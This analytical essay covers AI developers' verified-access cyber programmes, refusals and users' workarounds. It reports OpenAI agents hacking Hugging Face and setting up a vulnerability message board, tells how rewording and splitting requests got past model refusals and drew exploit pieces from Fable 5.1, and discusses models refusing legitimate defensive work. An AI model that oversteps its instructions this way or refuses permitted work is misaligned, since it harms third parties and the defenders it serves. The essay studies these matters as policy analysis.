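OpenAI began a pilot on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could serve either defence or attack. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that they might interrupt honest security work while it calibrated them. Individuals could reduce the interruptions by passing an automated identity check, and a few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited everyone from stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

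In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verified their identity on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Both groups got existing models with fewer blocks on defensive programming, security education and vulnerability research. People willing to prove they were professional defenders could ask for a higher tier with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which would also reverse-engineer compiled programs.

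A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria and to automate its checks over time.

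In May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: the public GPT-5.5, the same model for verified users, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes sample answers from each. When asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software, the public version refused or offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for the vulnerable version. The verified version wrote the exploit and a test server to run it against, but refused a further request to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote that attack and tested it on a local service. Verified GPT-5.5 still refused to steal passwords or deploy malware.

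In August OpenAI named the verified tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
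| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue switched off the classifiers, but that made almost no difference in this test, because the model itself still refused. A developer can turn off a classifier for one account. Refusals learned in training are part of the model's weights, which are the same for every user, so OpenAI trained a separate model for Red. The test is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for the defensive work it was meant for, such as malware analysis.

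By late November, OpenAI had settled on these terms:

| Access | Who can get it | Checks | What it allows | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | No security vetting | Code review, patching, threat modelling | Most work on exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: identity check, paid plan, hardware security key. Organisations: business verification | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Most penetration testing and exploit development |
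| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | Penetration testing and exploit development, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Work on systems without the owner's permission |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red organisations | A further approval and, by default, a list of permitted network addresses | The same work with a stronger model | As for Red |

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations verify their business through Persona, an identity-checking company, and OpenAI then checks their eligibility and suitability itself.

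These terms were tighter for individuals than the ones in August. OpenAI had described both tiers in August as open to approved individuals, but now individuals could apply only for Blue. Blue also no longer reduced refusals on the strongest general models, including Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher who passed every check got fewer refusals only on weaker models. OpenAI says it is working on extending this to Astra.

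OpenAI again started with strict limits when it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, giving it first to a small group of customers within the programme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI rated its hacking ability Critical, one level above the previous cyber model's High rating. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes this restriction to fear that the model could supercharge attacks. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers.

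### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had a single level and covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos. These are the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids |
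| What it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research on the most severe techniques |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was initially much more restrictive than OpenAI, but it now offers individuals its best model with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI has no equivalent offer for individuals. All three tiers still prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

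An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants have to document their work, which is better evidence of a legitimate purpose than a photo ID. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a published vulnerability. A small firm with neither can apply with its registration, two certified testers and either a redacted report or a client reference. An in-house team needs evidence of its company's security programme and of its own work.

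Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. At first, this excluded companies with a zero-retention agreement, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Now those that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it. For some users, verification has therefore meant giving up privacy. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* told users of the coding tool that Privacy Mode would be off whenever they used a verified Claude model. OpenAI handles retention separately from approval, and generally requires an additional safety system when a GPT-6 Cyber customer wants zero retention.

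Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its Life Sciences Verification Program, the equivalent for biologists. IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only in September, but by November researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has also told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. Approval in one field does not carry over to another, so a verified penetration tester still can't ask Mythos about virology.

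The US government has a larger role in Anthropic's programmes than in OpenAI's, judging by what the companies have published. Anthropic reviews every applicant to its Specialized tier with the government, though members of Project Glasswing moved into that tier without reapplying. OpenAI consulted federal and state officials about its approach and, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and British government testers. Officials could therefore help evaluate the model, but they had no role in approving individual customers.

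In early June Anthropic was extending Glasswing to more than fifteen countries, but after the export-control order only US organisations got its newest Mythos models at first. In September Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does not ban foreign applicants outright, but Anthropic considers the law where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A foreign company can't easily predict how Anthropic will apply these criteria.

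### What an identity check adds

In an invented example, 10,000 people send identically worded requests for an exploit, and 100 of them intend harm. A classifier that sees only the text must allow all the requests or block them all. If a verification programme admits 90% of the honest users and 5% of the attackers, the developer helps 8,910 honest users and five attackers. The share of attackers among those who get help falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,800. A better text classifier could not achieve this, because the requests are identical.

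Whether five attackers are too many depends on what each could do. A developer might accept five who could get help writing exploits against ordinary software, where defenders can patch and recover, but five who could get help with a pandemic pathogen would be far too many. This is a good reason to open a biology programme more slowly than a cybersecurity one.

An identity check alone shows who a user is but not what they intend to do. Much of its value probably comes from deterrence, because a verified user who attacks someone has left a name and, usually, a record of the conversation. Approving a person also doesn't authorise every job they might do. A tester with permission to attack one client's network could use the model to attack another's. OpenAI and Anthropic both require authorisation for each target, but a model usually can't confirm who owns a system, so the companies rely on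 what the customer tells them and on monitoring.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and misbehaving agents

Verified accounts are more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones, so both companies have tightened their login rules. OpenAI gave individuals until 1 October to register a physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even in its lowest tier, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model.

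These measures should stop most outside thieves, but not a member who lends out an account. Both companies forbid resale and require separate approval to serve customers. Anthropic also caps the number of users in its upper tiers, and an organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in every workspace until it complies.

Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts involved. It apologised and asked their owners to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access. It did not describe the fault in its notice, so outsiders can't tell whether unqualified people had been using those accounts.

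Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the check honestly. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team and Specialized users, but not for Defense Access, the broadest tier. On its Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. This tier therefore relies heavily on monitoring. Under Anthropic's new system for business customers, automated checks run on data that the customer stores, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. An employer has good reason to catch a rogue employee, but this arrangement is much weaker if the organisation itself is the attacker.

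Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had set up a message board where they posted vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advised customers to isolate the models and have a second system review risky actions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio praised this advice but pointed out that the customer's own infrastructure has to enforce it.

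Goller also said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, a problem Daybreak Blue was meant to fix. An organisation under attack can't wait two weeks for approval, so verification works best for defenders who apply before they need access.

### Who fails to qualify, and who benefits most

Independent researchers can't apply as individuals for either company's penetration-testing tier, however good their record. OpenAI allows a few exceptions but takes no applications for them. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain a failed identity check. This fits badly with the promise of clear criteria made in April, though publishing every detail of the checks would help impostors pass them.

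Large firms have an easier time getting verified. Of the 17 companies that OpenAI named as early participants in April, eight were banks or asset managers, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. These firms already have single sign-on, compliance certificates and staff to complete the paperwork. Early access also gives them a head start in finding flaws in their own products.

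The developers have responded mainly with funding. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in February, and its *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion for defenders. Anthropic set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source security. Credits make the models cheaper, but users still need approval. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, aimed at nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure, says that applying doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

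Both companies also let security vendors build the models into products and services. A hospital or small business that would never apply for access can then benefit from the models without unverified users getting direct control of them. But it benefits as a customer of a large firm such as CrowdStrike or IBM, so this answer to the exclusion objection strengthens the large-firm objection.

### Refusals after approval

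Approved users still run into blocks. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% in OpenAI's test suggests that the new model fixed much of the problem. Anthropic warns members of every tier to expect some blocks on permitted work. In a September letter, Anthropic (2026) asked one applicant to report suspected false positives through a form, so that staff could review each block and refine the safeguards.

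Some apparent refusals come from setup mistakes. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. An administrator has to enable it for the right project or group, and users of OpenAI's Codex app must then switch it on. This keeps the permissive mode away from people who don't need it. But a user who gets a refusal may not know whether a setting, the tier or the model caused it, and an approval that works unpredictably is of limited use in an emergency.

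### Wider access, or less pressure on the public limit?

There is good evidence that verified access can expand. In early June Anthropic said it intended to bring Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations through the Cyber Verification Program, and it did so in October. Public limits loosened over the same months. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected its public Opus 5 safeguards to intervene about 85% less than Fable 5's, while verified users could get an even looser version. This suggests that exemptions for verified users did not remove all pressure to improve the public model.

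But the public gains came in work that a classifier can recognise as fairly safe, such as searching source code for flaws. Penetration testing, exploit development and professional biology stayed blocked. The people who lose most from those blocks are also the most likely to qualify for an exemption. Once exempt, they have less reason to complain about the public limit, so the developer hears mainly from people with less influence.

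Exempting verified users can reduce the expected loss from over-blocking even if it makes the public limit permanent. Let s be the share of the monthly loss from over-blocking that the exemption removes, and r the chance that the developer would otherwise have lifted a needless public limit. If the exemption lets through no harm but makes the public limit permanent, it still reduces the expected loss from over-blocking when s is greater than r. With the worked example's numbers and r = 0.5, that loss is about 18.7 without an exemption and about 15.5 with one that removes 60% of the monthly loss.

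So verified access is probably worth having even if it does reduce the pressure. However, the average doesn't show that the remaining 40% falls entirely on people who can't qualify or won't submit to the checks.

Neither company has promised these people eventual access. In May, OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as verification and monitoring improved, which means more verified users rather than a looser public model. Anthropic likewise made opening high-risk security work conditional on a better way to restrict it to people it knew to be legitimate. Both companies seem to intend verification to be a permanent requirement for penetration testing and exploit development.

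## What blocked users do: workarounds, switching and lost trust

Some people who can't get verified, or who won't submit to the checks, reword their requests until one gets through. Others switch to another company's model or run one without safeguards on their own machines. Many security professionals described doing these things in 2026, but their accounts don't show how common these workarounds were.

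### Defenders who moved to open-weight models

The best-documented switch followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The site's security team used an AI pipeline to examine 17,600 intrusion logs. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), Claude Opus and Fable refused most requests to analyse the attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier.

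Hugging Face, quoted in The Stack, said that running GLM on its own servers also kept the attacker's data inside the company. But switching models delayed the response, according to *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's threat research group, Talos. The essay also points out that most organisations could not have switched so quickly, because running open-weight models isn't their business. Fable's wide safety margin can't explain all the refusals, since Opus has lighter safeguards and also refused.

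On 23 July TechCrunch published complaints from offensive security researchers, who attack systems to test them. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) retells them for Russian readers. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, said the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM.

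Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, gave a different reason for running models locally. An unpublished vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, and Crowdfense doesn't want its material to leave the company's systems. His colleagues use cloud models mainly for reverse engineering and do the more sensitive work on local ones. Crowdfense would presumably still keep that work off Claude if Anthropic lifted every block.

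Security vendors have also begun to build products that can switch models when one refuses. The Agentic SOC Alliance, which fifteen of them founded in July, has proposed a common design for this. Refusals are only part of the reason. TechTarget also reports that in tests by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models found surprisingly different ones.

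Blocked users can also reword their requests. ExtraHop, which sells threat detection software, asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most did the same investigation once ExtraHop's staff described it as odd network behaviour and broke it into steps, though one major model refused every version. An attacker gains little from this example, because the answer helps to detect an attack. But Trajectory Labs' testers used a similar method to get pieces of exploits from Fable 5.1. People who learn to remove suspicious words from a request can also keep doing so and teach others.

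Blocks still annoyed people after Anthropic loosened the limits. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026), a software engineer describes how Claude Code found a security problem in his own product and its safeguards then stopped it. He objected to the identity check and other verification terms, and finished the job with GLM 5.3 on a European host.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in September that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. He was describing other people's intentions, and a routing company benefits when customers use several models.

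This is good evidence that some defenders switched and that vendors are preparing for more switching. None of these accounts includes how many people left or how much of their work they moved. Usage figures from the summer would be hard to interpret, because Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June and the government order itself alarmed defenders. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the order set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In September Anthropic cut some prices and loosened its safeguards on the same day, so either change could explain any return of customers then.

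A routing company could measure the effect much more directly by counting the requests Claude refused, finding what share customers then sent to another model, and checking whether those customers also moved their other requests. Cisco Talos advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests, which would be a first step.

### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. Page 13 of its 319-page system card described a safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Fable would still answer such a request, but Anthropic would make the answer worse. Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations, or add a small set of weights trained for the purpose. The user would get no notice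 and no fallback to Opus.

Anthropic said it was concerned that it might speed up other developers building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated the effect at about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic dropped the estimate when it rewrote the passage two days later.

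An average of 0.03% is a poor measure of the effect on the people involved. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic and received all the degraded answers, Anthropic would have degraded about 30% of their requests. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* raises the same objection to Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions.

Secrecy also makes users doubt answers that nobody has tampered with. Suppose Fable gives a poor answer to 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, and every deliberately degraded answer is poor. When a user gets a poor answer, the chance that Anthropic degraded it on purpose is less than 1% for an average user but about 90% for a researcher in the affected group. Researchers can't tell which group they are in, so they have reason to distrust every weak result, including results from benchmarks they run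 on the model.

Critics reacted within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. As Ball's remark suggests, people who learn of one hidden limit start to doubt a company's reasons for the visible ones.

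Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company said Fable would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity. A spokesperson told Goldman "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

In a statement included in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. The company said users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic ship quickly with very few false positives. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the visible version.

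This trade-off is real, but the explanation leaves out that people can't report a mistake they don't know about, so a developer that hides its safeguards loses the complaints that normally reveal false positives. Visible safeguards let users notice and report these mistakes. For example, on the Wednesday after launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a notice that Opus would answer instead. By the time the article came out, Fable was answering the question normally.

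The episode comes fairly close to separating complaints about strictness from complaints about secrecy, because Anthropic kept the restriction and mainly changed whether users could see it. The visible version had more false positives, so critics who minded only the strictness should have become angrier. Lambert's reaction suggests that he also minded the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why AI research did not have a visible classifier too. After the change, he wrote that it addressed a key concern of his, but not all of the broken trust. The blogger thezvi likewise thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limit, but had made a serious mistake "on top of this".

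Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while denying it to others. An on-screen notice doesn't address that complaint. Concealment probably made the reaction so fierce, but some of the resentment was about power and would have arisen without it.

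The loss of trust may have lasted beyond the apology, and may help explain why many users wrongly suspected in July that Anthropic had made the returning model less intelligent. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code, so the hidden limit wasn't the only possible source of the suspicion.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Researchers have measured how people respond to blocks in a few older cases, of which Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the closest in subject. The Italian data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the concerns.

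Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italian users with Austrian, French and Spanish users in the four working days before and the four after Italy's ChatGPT ban. If activity changed only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause.

The study found that losing access to ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on how much Italian users produced. The chance that a user would resolve a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's programming answers in 2023 were often wrong in ways a beginner would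 miss.

These results replace a more dramatic finding in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied about 8,000 users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% for two days. That figure counted only releases of finished software, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The paper's broader measures of output showed no significant change. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week, so the size of the loss is still in dispute.

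The evidence on workarounds comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper, which compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by roughly 9%, but use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

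People started searching for ways round the ban on the first working day, so a developer can't count on a short restriction ending before users have learned to get round it. The search data don't show whether anyone succeeded, and they cover all internet users, not just programmers.

Other parts of the Italian case don't generalize well. Italians could use a VPN to regain access to the same model, but a VPN doesn't get around Fable's classifiers, which screen what users ask rather than where they are. Users who want to avoid those classifiers need a jailbreak or another model. The small loss of output in Italy is also weak evidence about 2026, when models can do work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

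### Age checks on pornography sites

Age-verification laws give users a choice between a strict provider and a lax one, which is closer to choosing between Claude and GLM. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 US states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them.

In a 2025 study, David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in each of these states with searches in a weighted mix of states without such a law. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site to comply, fell by about half. Searches for XVideos, a large site that did not comply, rose by nearly half, and searches for VPNs rose by about a quarter. In most of these states Pornhub complied by blocking everyone, so many users were reacting to a closed site rather than a request for identification.

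Searches for Pornhub fell by about half and searches for XVideos rose by about half, but not everyone who left Pornhub necessarily went to XVideos. If Pornhub had started with 100 searches for every 50 for XVideos, it would have lost about 50 and XVideos would have gained fewer than 25. The rest might have gone to smaller sites, used a VPN or given up. Searches also don't match visits exactly, because people can search for a site without visiting it or visit it without searching.

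A VPN would have worked for almost anyone who tried one, at least on the European sites covered by *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026). The study tested 154 adult sites through two commercial VPN services, connecting from countries that don't require age checks. One site blocked the VPNs and two checked ages everywhere, but the other 151 could be reached without any check. A restriction this easy to evade can still change behaviour, because some people won't make even a small effort.

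This suggests that a developer's safeguards deter casual misuse better than determined misuse. A teenager acting on impulse may give up at an identity check, but someone planning an attack on a company will spend an afternoon installing GLM. The sites that gain visitors from age checks are those that ignore the law, and they may be careless about other protections too. Similarly, a blocked AI user who moves to a model without safeguards loses all of them, including those unrelated to the block.

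### Tumblr and the users who left

Neither of these studies shows what happens after a restriction ends, but the blogging site Tumblr is a rough guide. It banned adult content in December 2018, a month after Apple had removed its app from the App Store over child sexual abuse material. Tumblr's automated filters flagged many harmless pictures. The analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that visits fell 29%, from 521 million that December to 370 million in February 2019. February is a short month, so the fall in daily visits was closer to 21%, and some of December's visitors were probably saving their pages before the ban.

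In November 2022, under a new owner, Tumblr allowed nudity again but not explicit sex. A year later Matt Mullenweg, the owner's chief executive, told staff that the company's work on Tumblr since 2019 had failed to lift usage and revenue above their earlier peaks. He moved most of those staff to other projects.

So partial relaxation after four years did not restore what Tumblr had lost. This outcome is weak evidence about the ban itself, because Tumblr had other problems before 2018 and never lifted the whole restriction. The comparison with AI is also loose, because people left Tumblr together with the friends and artists they followed and had little reason to come back alone. Someone who uses Claude for programming can return whether or not others do.

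Software that switches models automatically should make returning easier still. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects refusals and sends only the refused prompts to a model the company controls. Anthropic then loses the blocked requests but keeps the rest of the customer's work, and it gets the blocked requests back as soon as it stops refusing them. A company that has bought its own hardware to run GLM has less reason to return. The worked example assumes that a fifth of c persists after the safeguards are lifted. These cases suggest that this share is too high for customers with gateways and may be too low for those with their own machines.

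### When switching defeats the purpose

Whether switching defeats a restriction depends on who switches and how much the substitute can do. Suppose the substitute offers a fraction *s* of the help that the restriction withholds. If a fraction *a* of attackers switch, the restriction prevents only 1 − *a* × *s* of the harm it would prevent if none of them switched. If a fraction *d* of honest users switch, the loss from over-blocking falls to 1 − *d* × *s* of what it would be if none of them did.

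The table applies this to the worked example with r = 0.5, where strict safeguards prevent an expected harm of 25 and lose 18.7 through over-blocking. The shares are invented.

| Attackers who switch | Honest users who switch | Share of the help the substitute gives | Harm prevented | Loss from over-blocking | Better launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 25.0 | 18.7 | Strict |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 18.8 | 14.0 | Strict |
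| 80% | 30% | 0.2 | 21.0 | 17.6 | Strict |
| 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 15.0 | 15.9 | Open |
| 80% | 30% | 0.9 | 7.0 | 13.6 | Open |

If attackers and honest users switch equally often, the harm that strict safeguards prevent and the harm they do to honest users shrink in proportion, so the better choice stays the same. Strictness becomes the worse choice when attackers switch much more readily and the substitute is good. With the shares in the last three rows, that happens when the substitute gives about 44% of the withheld help. Attackers probably switch more readily, because many security teams need their employer's permission to run a Chinese model and criminals don't.

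A substitute's quality is easier to test than people's willingness to switch to it, but there is little public evidence of how good GLM is. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) cites a report that GLM 5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Fable 5 in a July test in which developers compared code for web pages without knowing which model had written it. Neither result measures how well these models write exploits, and the model behind Fable was far better at this than Opus 4.8.

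If GLM 5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, it offers almost none of the extra ability that Fable's classifiers withhold, because blocked Fable users already get Opus. In that case, s is close to zero for Fable's limits, and attackers can't get around them by switching to GLM. But s is close to one for Opus's own safeguards. When Opus refused to help Hugging Face read its logs, it withheld help that any attacker could get from a free download.

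Cisco Talos therefore goes too far in arguing that restrictions increasingly burden defenders without giving them a capability edge. That is probably true of much routine security work, but the essay includes no test showing that it is true of the hardest work. The argument gets stronger with time, as it did for GPT-2, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. Developers could track the rise in s by testing each new open-weight model on the tasks they block, then lift the block on any task where the open model does about as well as theirs.

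For catastrophic misuse, the most determined attacker matters more than the average one. That attacker will certainly look for a substitute, so the restriction protects only as long as no good substitute exists. The accounts of people moving to GLM are about security work, and they are not evidence that an open-weight model could replace Mythos for someone designing a pathogen.

Switching also makes attacks harder to detect, a drawback the table leaves out. Anthropic can look for attacks in its own traffic, but nobody monitors a model running on an attacker's own computer. If an open-weight model would answer a borderline request equally well, the developer may prevent more harm by answering it and monitoring for misuse than by refusing.

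## Drug restrictions that were later lifted: clozapine and mifepristone

The strict limits on Claude are too recent for us to know how they will change over time, but US drug regulation has a much longer record. Since 1938, companies have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, and the agency has kept special limits on some approved drugs for decades. It has ended its programme of limits on clozapine, a treatment for schizophrenia, and relaxed its limits on the abortion pill mifepristone.

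### Trials before sale, and limits after it

The 1938 law required evidence that a drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, the company could start selling it. Congress made the law much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. According to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, submit their plans before testing it on people, and wait for the FDA's decision however long it took.

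A drug regulator can make the same two errors as a safety classifier. It can approve a useless or harmful drug (a false negative), or it can reject or delay a drug that would have helped (a false positive). Larger trials reduce both errors, but patients wait longer for the results.

A 2007 law lets the FDA require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for drugs that are too useful to reject but too dangerous to sell freely. In the strictest programmes, doctors and pharmacies must register, patients must enrol, and the pharmacist must withhold the drug until a test result arrives. This is similar to releasing an AI model with strict safeguards, because the drug is on the market but some people who would benefit from it go without.

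### What the 1962 law cost

From 1957 to 1961, companies introduced 233 drugs in the United States that contained a compound new to the market. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs followed demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then predicted how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without that year's drug law, and blamed the law for the entire shortfall.

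Peltzman also found little sign that the law had kept out bad drugs. By experts' ratings, fewer than one in ten new drugs was ineffective, both before and after 1962. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he estimated that the missing drugs could have prevented sickness and death worth $300 million to $400 million a year, and that weaker competition added $50 million a year to drug prices.

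Grabowski and colleagues object that this method attributes the effects of all other changes around 1962 to the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, better toxicology had made testing more expensive, and researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. The FDA first argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, and later that research opportunities had run out.

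Britain offers a partial test. It had the same science and suffered more directly from thalidomide, but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. New drugs became rarer there too, so the US law can't easily explain the whole decline. But many drugs sold in Britain came from US laboratories, and fewer of those arrived after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues found no significant break in the productivity of British research when Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, in sharp contrast to the United States after 1962. The US law therefore probably prevented or delayed useful drugs, but fewer than Peltzman thought, so his dollar figures are probably too high.

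### How strict a trial should be

By convention, a drug trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one about an 80% chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these numbers came from other industries, such as manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than rejecting a cancer drug that works. They look instead for the trial that minimises expected harm to patients. Leaving out harm during the trial itself, that harm is

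qαA + (1 − q)βB

Here q is the chance that the drug is ineffective, α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, and A is the harm of approving it. β is the chance that the trial rejects an effective drug, and B is the harm of rejecting it. Montazerhodjat and Lo took the severity of each disease from US data on death and disability and assumed that an ineffective drug also has side effects.

The table gives some of their results for α. The last column is a separate calculation of β, the chance of rejecting a good drug at each threshold in a trial of the conventional size.

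| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug (α) | Effective drugs rejected (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 3% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% | 8% |
| Conventional rule for all diseases | 2.5% | 20% |
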